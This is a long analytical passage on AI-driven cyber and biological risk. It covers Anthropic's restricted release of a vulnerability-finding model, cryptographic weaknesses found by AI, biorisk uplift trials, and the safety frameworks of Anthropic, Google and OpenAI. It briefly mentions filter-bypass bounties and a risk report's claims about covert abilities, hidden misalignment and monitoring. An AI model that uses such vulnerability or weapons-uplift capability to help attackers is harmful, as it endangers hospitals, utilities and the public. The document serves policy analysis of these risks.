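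Essential services are a particular worry. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for old weaknesses that AI can now uncover. Years of underinvestment have lengthened the exposure window for these services, and AI developers cannot shorten it by changing their models.

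### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to about 50 organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). At that point 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

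By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is free for anyone to use and often depends on volunteers. For these projects it published figures for each stage, covering the flaws rated high or critical:

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
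| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Of the 1,752 flaws checked, nearly all by outside security firms, 1,587 were real, although many were less serious than the model had estimated. Some maintainers asked for reports before anyone had checked them, so the total reported includes unchecked flaws, 175 of which the model had rated high or critical.

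Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, and barely 1% of all the possible serious flaws the model had flagged. Anthropic says this is because many reports were still within the 90-day window, some fixes are released without an announcement, and maintainers were overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also says that serious flaws take two weeks to fix on average, but the programme was so new that this average could include only the quicker repairs.

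Even the 75 includes fixes that have been written but not yet installed. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The library's maintainers have repaired the flaw, but each device stays exposed until its manufacturer passes on the fix and its owner accepts it.

Companies fixed flaws in their own code much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of another Anthropic product, which used a weaker model, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says companies are faster because their staff can change their own code without going through volunteers and a disclosure process.

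In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. A restricted release like this delays attackers from getting a working attack, but it helps only those who install their fixes before the delay ends.

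### HAWK, a weakness found before anyone was exposed

Some flaws are in the mathematics that the code implements rather than in the code itself. Two similar discoveries from 2026 differ greatly in risk.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a browser check that a website is genuine. Its designers had entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, for signatures that would stay secure against quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break most signature schemes now in use. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

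Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would have restored the original security, but small keys were much of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published the paper on 28 July. PostQuantum.com reports that the designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

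Nobody had to update any computers. Expected harm is the product of chance, exposure, harm and response, and it was zero because the number exposed was zero, however good the attack. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, is an even clearer example. Researchers broke it completely in an hour on a laptop, a far worse failure than HAWK's, but NIST was still choosing its standards then too.

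The HAWK result was also easy to check. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. Subtler results take longer to check, and in cryptography, as in software, checking has replaced finding as the slow part of the work. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model took a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that the method was right.

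### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) notes in the joint statement that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The discovery changed only who knew about them. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

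The NSA and two other US agencies assessed that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

A countermeasure already exists. NIST has published *post-quantum* standards, which rest on different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. What remains is delivery, and some users are well ahead of others:

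- About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, by Whitehouse's estimate.
- Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than before.
- US government agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems, depending on the type of cryptography, and until 2035 for the rest, as Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report.
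- Britain's timetable is similar, with 2031 for the highest priorities and 2035 for completion, according to CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate*.

If hostile governments had a working attack at the start of 2029, the two AI companies would have no exposure window. An important government system would be exposed for two years if it moved at the end of 2030, and for seven if it moved at the end of 2035. The 70% figure is encouraging, but it probably makes the overall position look better than it is, because a few large websites and browser makers can protect a great deal of traffic at once, while factory controllers and old government databases have to be changed one by one.

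Encrypted data also differs from ordinary software because a later fix does not protect copies that somebody has already taken. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read once they can. Suppose an agency moves to the new standards in 2030 and its medical records should stay private until 2050. Anyone who copied the records in 2029 and has a working attack by 2050 can still read them. When secrets must be kept for a long time, much of the damage may be impossible to repair even before the attack exists.

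The secrecy around the announcement slows attackers, but it also leaves owners unsure which of their systems to repair first. The NSA partly addressed this problem by telling operators of sensitive networks to remove several older methods, without saying whether anyone had broken them. It suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet switch.

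The new standards may also need to be replaced eventually. On 30 November Anthropic published a separate, theoretical attack by quantum computers on the mathematics behind two of them. The attack has no practical effect today, and the NSA left its advice on those standards unchanged, but Anthropic said the result lowers its long-term confidence in that family of methods. This supports the NSA's request that new equipment be able to change algorithms again later. A device that can accept only one replacement could end up like the water company's controller.

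### Whether faster discovery helps defenders

The optimistic case is that repairs last. Once every copy of a program has the fix, no attacker can use that flaw, however good their models become. Developers can also run a model on new code and remove flaws before release, when no users have to install an update. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the signatories of the August letter called the present period the "defenders' window" because AI lets defenders clear weaknesses that have built up for years.

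The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding weaknesses in cryptography, because the world is already replacing its algorithms and can still change its choices. HAWK fits this argument well. Green makes an exception for the possibility that AI might undermine all of the hard problems cryptographers rely on. The November result is a small step in that direction, but it is still far from that outcome.

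On the pessimistic view, discovering flaws does little good if repairs cannot keep up. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* compares the situation to an economy with rising prices and stagnant output. Reports of flaws are increasing and taking longer to resolve. Some programmes that accepted them have closed because of the backlog, including one run by cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

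Suppose volunteers can fix 10 serious flaws a month and a model reports 100 at once. If the finder publishes the details after 90 days, the volunteers will have fixed 30, and attackers will learn about 70 flaws that have no fix. Even if the volunteers worked twice as fast, 40 would remain. Delaying publication gives them more time, but it protects users only until attackers find the same flaws themselves.

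The disagreement seems to depend on that last condition. A model does not create the flaws it finds, so a private discovery adds almost no danger while attackers lack a comparable model. Once they have one, every unrepaired flaw is more dangerous than before, whether or not a defender knew about it. The gain to defenders therefore depends on whether they can repair flaws before their head start ends. Browser makers and cloud companies plainly can, and they will probably be safer as a result. A head start of 6 to 12 months is much less help to a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years.

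AI can also speed up some repairs. Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to write fixes, and Anthropic plans to shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them. But even when a model writes a fix in minutes, a water company still has to wait for permission to shut down a pump while it installs the fix, or for the money to buy a new controller. These delays were tolerable when attackers needed months, and shortening them will depend more on budgets and maintenance staff than on better models.

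## AI assistance with biological weapons: what the tests measure and leave out

Preparing for a deliberately released pathogen is harder than repairing a security flaw in software. In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic gave the difficulty of building strong defences as one reason for treating biological weapons as a priority. The biological danger from an AI model therefore depends partly on the vaccines, clinics and disease surveillance that also determine how many people die in a natural outbreak. AI companies mostly test the earlier question of whether a model would help someone make a weapon at all.

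### From an attempt to its victims

The expected harm from biological attacks is the product of three terms:

**expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance of success × deaths after a successful release**

The first two terms together give *p* in the earlier expected-harm product, and the last combines the other three factors.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a report from the research institute GovAI, divides the chain into six terms and estimates each one. It covers a single scenario, in which individuals or very small groups engineer a virus to start an epidemic. It compares the present with a future in which AI models help another 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work, and help attackers to write plans that an expert panel rates as satisfactory. Where the figures differ between groups, the table gives those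 for graduates.

| Term | Without such AI | With such AI | What AI evaluations do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of graduates | 20 million | 20 million | Take no account of it |
| Share able to do the laboratory work | 1% | 11% | Measure it in part |
| Share caught or stopped | Same in both | Same in both | Mostly leave it to guesswork |
| Share who try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million | Leave it to guesswork |
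| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | Ignore it |
| Deaths in the epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Ignore it |

In Righetti's model, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These are middle values from a simulation, so multiplying the model's terms does not give exactly these results. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model. Their median estimates were lower, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000 a year, and all of them were very unsure. Righetti's range for the future with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year.

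In this model, the number of people able to make a virus grows 11-fold, but the chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold. Righetti assumes that the newly able people are less likely to try than the trained biologists who could already do it, an assumption that no test of an AI model can check.

The deaths term is even less certain. Righetti's range for it runs from 100,000 to 10 million, a hundredfold spread, compared with a sevenfold effect from AI. Some of that spread comes from not knowing which pathogen an attacker would use, and some from not knowing how well health services would respond. Holding the term fixed is a reasonable way to isolate what AI adds, but the resulting estimate of 14,000 assumes a particular, unstated level of preparedness.

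### A better model and a better defence

Suppose attackers make one attempt every ten years, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success kills a million people. Expected deaths are 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 a year. If a new AI model doubles the chance of success to 2%, while faster detection and treatment halve the deaths per successful attack to 500,000, expected deaths are still 1,000 a year.

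Without the model, the better defence would have cut expected deaths to 500 a year, so the model adds 500 a year. An assessor who compared only the totals before and after would miss these added deaths. Successful attacks are also twice as likely as before, though each kills half as many people.

Now suppose that only some countries have the new defence, and that 60% of the deaths would otherwise have occurred in those countries.

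| Expected deaths per year | Before | New model, defence everywhere | New model, defence in some countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that get the defence | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Other countries | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| World | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 |

The whole increase falls on the countries without the defence. The protected countries could bring the world total back to 1,000 by cutting their deaths by 83% instead of half, but people elsewhere would still face twice the risk they did before. The table probably also understates deaths in the protected countries, because an epidemic spreading unchecked abroad would keep causing new cases there.

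Timing also matters, because a company can release a model worldwide in a day, whereas COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to develop and much longer to reach poor countries. If the defence reached every country three years after the model, expected deaths would be 2,000 a year until then, or 3,000 extra deaths over the three years.

### Knowledge benchmarks

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, June 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that knowledge benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

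In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) consider the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the common tests. SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, designed it around practical laboratory problems whose answers are not on the internet. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The best model in the original study scored 43.8%, according to Chan and colleagues. By February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 48.3%. Anthropic was reporting the score only to follow the trend, because all its tested models beat the experts.

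A low score on a hard benchmark can support an inability argument, but a high score is much harder to interpret. In one set of questions, for example, models must find errors that the test's designers planted in published laboratory instructions, but an attacker could look up the correct version. Even the best benchmark helps estimate only one of Righetti's six terms, the share of people able to do the work, and only indirectly, because it tests the model rather than a person using it.

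### Planning trials

Planning trials study whether AI helps people plan an attack. In an early classroom exercise at MIT, students without scientific training used chatbots to do this, but there was no comparison group, so nobody could tell how far they would have got with a search engine. Two later trials had comparison groups. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a RAND trial that randomly gave some of its 45 participants a language model as well as the internet, and found no statistically significant improvement in their plans. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 undergraduates, and also found no statistically significant gain from GPT-4.

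A stronger model produced a larger effect in 2025. Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a rubric. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. Every plan still contained errors that would have made it fail.

Anthropic had set the level of concern at 2.8 times, which corresponds to a score of 70%. But the published margin on the 63% score is 13 points either way, so the trial could not reliably establish whether the model was above or below that level.

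A score 2.53 times as high also does not make an attack 2.53 times as likely to succeed, because the effect depends on which steps stop people in practice. If an attack had ten steps and the scores were the chance of getting each step right, the chance of getting all ten right would rise from about one in a million to 1%, a factor of roughly 10,000. If the attack instead depended on one difficult step with which the model gave no help, the chance would not change. A total score does not show which steps stop people.

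### Trials with novices

Two controlled trials from February 2026 tested novices on the work itself. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covered only work done on a computer. Ten people from fields such as philosophy and English answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer programming tasks, usually one each. Chan and colleagues report that, across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The effect is big, but it was measured in few people, especially for the written questions.

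The other trial took place in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes it as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. The trial assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on harmless tasks that stood in for parts of making a virus. The models did not significantly increase the share who finished, though they seemed to help people start tasks and get further through the steps. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from a written description.

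Of these tests, the laboratory trial comes closest to measuring the share of people able to do the work. It offers some reassurance about the models of mid-2025, but in a trial of this size, one or two extra successes could easily be due to chance. Yet if AI raised the share of able graduates by just 2 percentage points, the number of people capable of the work in Righetti's model would rise by 400,000.

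Ho and Berg point out that a laboratory trial may exaggerate the danger, because the organisers supply a working laboratory that an attacker would have to find. It may also understate the danger, because a determined attacker could keep trying for much longer than a volunteer. Experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted attributed part of the difficulty of measurement to biology itself, because results vary from place to place and depend so much on practical skill that it is hard to set a baseline.

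None of the trials, on paper or at the bench, measures how many people would die.

### Sceptics and their critics

Peppin and colleagues concluded in December 2024 that the evidence did not support the popular concern about AI and biological weapons. The trials that compared models with the internet had found no significant gain. Information is also only an early requirement, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The researchers cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They wanted others to study the whole chain of steps, from intention to release, instead of testing only models' knowledge of biology.

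The first part of this case fairly summarized trials on GPT-4 and its contemporaries, but it is much weaker now because the planning trial with Claude Opus 4 and the computer-based trial both found large gains over using the internet. SecureBio's test also weakens the argument that models only repeat what a search engine would find, since its questions were meant to have no answer online. The argument about physical work is better supported, because the laboratory trial found no significant increase in the number of people who finished.

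Those who see a rising risk reply that the physical obstacles are smaller than sceptics think. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn that safety assessments may create a false sense of security if they rely on *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that is hard to put into words, as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined individual can overcome such obstacles in chemistry, but not how often people fail, and living material may be harder to work with than chemicals.

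Ho and Berg take a middle position. They agree that written tests do not measure manual skill or access to a laboratory, but note that virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles. Models have also improved a good deal since the laboratory trial. Anthropic judged in 2026 that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The sceptics' strongest evidence will remain more than a year out of date until someone repeats the laboratory trial with current models.

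Cross and Carus (2025) attribute the rarity of biological attacks to the weapons' limited military usefulness and the unusual revulsion they cause. Both reasons seem likely to restrain governments and armies more than a lone attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) shows that some people are interested, listing biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But asking a chatbot for help is very different from attempting an attack, so the report hardly narrows the estimate of how many attacks will be attempted.

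Even the sceptics' "whole chain" ends when the attacker releases the pathogen. Both sides have argued mostly about the chance of success and paid much less attention to what health services could do afterwards.

### Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had to act before anyone had settled these questions. Its policy required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards, although the result of the planning trial was below the company's level of concern. Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional, and explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

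The company applied the protections because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it did not claim that it was. It could still rule this out for Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, whose users had scored 42% in the planning trial, so that model kept the lighter safeguards.

The stronger safeguards, as Anthropic described them in February 2026, include filters that check requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. The company also vets customers who need an exemption, pays up to $45,000 to anyone who finds a new general way around the filters, and protects the model's parameters more closely against theft.

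Ho and Berg concluded that the tests behind the decision were not strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. They were more critical of how little the company had published. For example, Anthropic had described a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk, but had not explained whether a score could exceed 100%, as it would if a baseline of 25% rose fivefold to 125%.

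Their conclusion seems right, given the stakes. In Righetti's model, AI that passes both thresholds adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. A 10% chance that a model had reached that level would therefore mean about 1,200 expected deaths a year, while a false alarm would cost some money and frustrate some biologists. Expected deaths would be lower if the world could contain an outbreak quickly, but Anthropic's stated reason concerned only the model's growing knowledge and capabilities.

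Nine months later the company still did not know whether the protections had been necessary. It was unsure how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about tacit knowledge, and its tests had to substitute safer tasks for the dangerous ones.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, rates the biological risk from its models as low but not negligible. It also corrects the first report, which in February rated the risk from known kinds of weapon as very low. The company now thinks it should have said low.

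The correction came from Anthropic discovering a gap in its safeguards, not from a new test or a change in public health. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's biological filters had not been running on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models' answers. The gap lasted 11 months and covered about 50,000 people. A review of the conversations found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company now thinks it more likely that other gaps remain undiscovered.

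Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of weapon, which might be far worse than anything in nature. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic judges that its models fall below the new threshold. But it acknowledges that they may provide significant help, which probably would have put them over the old one.

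The August report also puts numbers on the chain for these new weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, sets them out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026):

- The chance that a given well-resourced group makes an attempt is 1% to 10%.
- The chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19 is also 1% to 10%.
- The chance that somebody then uses the weapon or lets it escape is 5% to 20% per decade.

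Multiplying the figures gives a chance for each group of 1 in 200,000 at the low end and 1 in 500 at the high end. The overall estimates that Mowshowitz reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, would fit about ten such groups. Mowshowitz considers several figures too low. Anthropic itself cites evidence that secret weapons programmes already exist, so a 10% ceiling on attempts looks odd, and laboratories have let pathogens escape before. Mowshowitz also objects that even 1 in 50 is uncomfortably high for an event of this size.

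All three steps come before the first patient falls ill. According to the report, the harm that follows from a new weapon could be at least ten times that of COVID-19. But the toll of COVID-19 already reflects a public-health response. Watson and colleagues estimated from excess deaths that vaccines prevented 63% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred in their first year. If so, the same virus without vaccines would have killed about 2.7 times as many people in that year. Comparing a new weapon with COVID-19 therefore assumes some unstated level of public-health response.

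Anthropic does consider public-health defences, but only as a general cause for concern. In February the company wrote that it was hard to imagine AI-assisted countermeasures outweighing AI-assisted risks in this field. That may well be true, since much of the delay in the Bundibugyo outbreak came from trials and delivery, which AI cannot easily speed up. However, the published estimate for new weapons leaves out the public-health response, so its three probabilities would not have to change even if every country halved the time it needed to detect an outbreak.

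### Screening DNA orders

Some countermeasures work before anyone is infected. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist manufacturers, who can check whether an order matches a known dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Chan and colleagues call this step a critical control point because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule. In Righetti's chain, screening raises the share of attackers who are stopped.

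Screening, like an email filter against phishing, works regardless of which model the attacker used, including an open-weight one. But Chan and colleagues warn that AI-assisted design may make existing screening software less reliable, so manufacturers will have to keep updating it.

According to the Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, existing US frameworks improve screening for federally funded research but do not bind all private manufacturers. The centre wants these manufacturers to verify their customers, follow best practice in checking orders and report suspicious ones.

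Partial screening protects less than partial vaccination, because an attacker, unlike a virus, can look for gaps. If manufacturers with 90% of the market screen their orders, an attacker can order from the other 10% if they know which manufacturers those are. Voluntary screening will still catch careless attackers and those who don't know which manufacturers don't screen. To stop the others, governments would have to make screening compulsory in every country from which a manufacturer can ship.

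## How AI safety frameworks treat conditions outside the model

AI companies control their models and the services through which customers use them, but they don't control DNA manufacturers, hospitals or the people who install software fixes. Their published safety frameworks therefore consist mostly of tests and safeguards for models. The frameworks also cover outside conditions, but often in a footnote, an exception or the wording of a definition. The outside condition that companies mention most is the behaviour of their rivals.

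### Capability thresholds as stand-ins for risk

A company could define its limit as a *risk threshold*, which caps the likelihood and severity of harm, for example at a certain number of expected deaths a year. A *capability threshold* is instead defined by what a model can do, such as give someone with a basic science degree significant help in making a biological weapon. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) found in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that AI developers' frameworks use capability thresholds more than any other kind.

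AI safety frameworks focus on capability mainly for practical reasons. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call capability an "imperfect proxy for risk" but say it is easier to evaluate. A company can get test scores before release, but to estimate harm it would need to know how many people will attempt an attack and how well health services will respond. Those were among the most uncertain terms in Righetti's estimate for biological weapons.

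Koessler and colleagues add that a risk threshold can help a developer decide where to put a capability threshold. Suppose a government tolerates at most 100 added deaths a year from one kind of attack. Attackers make one attempt every ten years, and a success would kill a million people if nobody responded. If *u* is again the share of harm that the response fails to prevent, the model may raise the chance of success by at most:

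**largest acceptable increase = 100 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000,000 × u) = 0.001 ÷ u**

With no response, *u* is 1 and the limit is 0.1 percentage points. If the response prevents 90% of deaths, the limit rises to 1 percentage point. A capability threshold derived this way depends on an assumption about vaccines and hospitals, so the developer should move the threshold when those change. None of the company thresholds described below includes a figure for *u*.

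### What AI Safety Levels took from biosafety levels

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) based on biosafety levels, which require increasingly strict precautions. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the company's models at the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone. Anthropic promised to pause development if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safeguards.

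Anthropic could borrow only part of the biosafety approach. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, whereas Anthropic was writing rules for models that nobody had built, and it left ASL-4 and above undefined. A laboratory also keeps its microbes inside, while an AI company sells access to its models. Besides measures against theft and escape, like those in biosafety, Anthropic therefore needed measures against misuse by customers, which have no close equivalent in biosafety.

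Biologists distinguish the risk group of a microbe from the biosafety level of a laboratory. Anthropic at first blurred the equivalent distinction for AI, because "ASL-3" could describe either a model or a set of safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reserved the term for safeguards in October 2024 and introduced separate capability thresholds for models. This brought its scheme closer to the biological one.

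Most risk group definitions have a clause on available prevention or treatment. The ASL definitions had none, but Anthropic wrote in a footnote that a model could drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, much as SARS-CoV-2 later moved from group 3 to group 2. The footnote did not specify how much defences would have to improve. It also did not cover defences getting weaker, although poliovirus shows that a pathogen's risk group may need to rise when immunity falls.

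### From lists of safeguards to arguments for safety

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Until then, a model that crossed a threshold triggered a set of required safeguards, as Claude Opus 4 did in 2025 when the company could not rule out that it had crossed one. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies finished only after stronger models had come out.
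- Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation.
- One company could not meet the highest requirements alone. RAND describes its strictest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, as "currently not possible".

The first reason concerns the measurement of models, and the other two concern conditions outside the company. The policy therefore changed partly because governments and other developers had not provided the help Anthropic had counted on.

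Version 3 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, a developer should now make a strong argument rather than follow a prescribed list of controls. For example, it should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, applies this approach to known biological and chemical weapons, new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research.

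Anthropic now publishes its own arguments in a Risk Report every three to six months. On misalignment, the August edition of *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm anyway. It discusses reversible and irreversible threats separately. In the expected-harm product, the claims about the models lower *p*, and the claim about safeguards lowers *u*. But the safeguards in its appendix are Anthropic's own, such as monitoring and isolated computing environments.

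An argument about risk can take account of public health more easily than a checklist can, but Anthropic's policy hardly requires it to. A Risk Report must cover threats, evidence about the models, and the company's safeguards. It could cover vaccines and hospitals only under "any other considerations" that matter to the analysis. The policy gives the most attention to conditions outside the company in its plan for addressing the threat of new biological and chemical weapons, where Anthropic commits to writing recommendations on early detection and response and sharing them with policymakers.

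Anthropic's promise to pause also came to depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety. If every rival with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them or delay. Otherwise, it may pause but has not promised to. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up with development.

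### Google's steps from inherent to residual risk

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, takes a model through five steps:

1. *Identify the risks.* Google tracks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category of automated AI research and misalignment. For each it defines Critical Capability Levels, the least ability a model would need to cause severe harm if it had no safeguards. Some categories also have a lower level for significant but less severe harm.
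2. *Assess inherent risk.* Testers measure the model's abilities without counting safeguards, giving it extra tools and computing power where an attacker might. An alert threshold warns them when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.
3. *Apply mitigations.* These include security against theft, training to refuse harmful requests, monitoring and checks on users' identity.
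4. *Assess residual risk.* Testers try to defeat the safeguards. For a model at a critical level, Google also writes a safety case.
5. *Decide whether to accept the risk.* An internal governance body makes this decision before any external release.

Google accepts a model below every level without further argument, because it considers such a model unable to contribute much to the harm. If a model is above a misuse level, Google weighs how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and how often people have misused similar ones. It also considers what other public models can do. If those models are about as capable and have few safeguards, Google thinks its own release probably adds little risk.

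The framework uses two baselines. A footnote defines the critical levels for misuse by comparison with a world without generative AI, but the decision to release a model may rest on a comparison with today's models. A model could far exceed the critical level and still be approved for release because competitors had already released something similar.

Google takes society's defences into account when it recommends how well developers should protect a model against theft. Its security levels follow a scale from RAND, and "2+" means level 2 with extra measures.

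| Ability | Security level | Google's reasoning about defences |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological and similar weapons | 2+ | Some defences are hard to build, but the attackers who would gain most are unlikely to steal the model |
| Help with cyberattacks | 2+ | Automated defence and social adaptation could limit the harm |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | Harm develops more slowly and social defences can work |
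| Substantial acceleration of AI research | 3 | Theft could reduce society's ability to adapt |
| Full automation of an AI research team | 4 | There may be no effective defence against rapidly improving systems |

This reasoning about countermeasures is unusually explicit, but it makes less difference than one might expect. Google assigns biological weapons and cyberattacks the same security level. It thinks biological weapons are harder to defend against, but it expects the people who would steal a model to build them to be less capable. Its reasoning about cyberattacks also relies on the potential of automated defence, which seems well ahead of current practice given how slowly organisations install software fixes.

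### OpenAI's test of whether harm has a remedy

OpenAI takes society's ability to respond into account earlier, when it chooses which dangers to track. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a danger must meet five criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists them as plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the last two "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable".

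Whether harm is irremediable depends on what remedies exist. A slow-acting danger could stop meeting this criterion once a good countermeasure became available, and OpenAI would then have grounds to stop tracking it. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement currently meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. But irremediability is treated as a yes-or-no test, which is also the weakness of the word "available" in a risk group definition.

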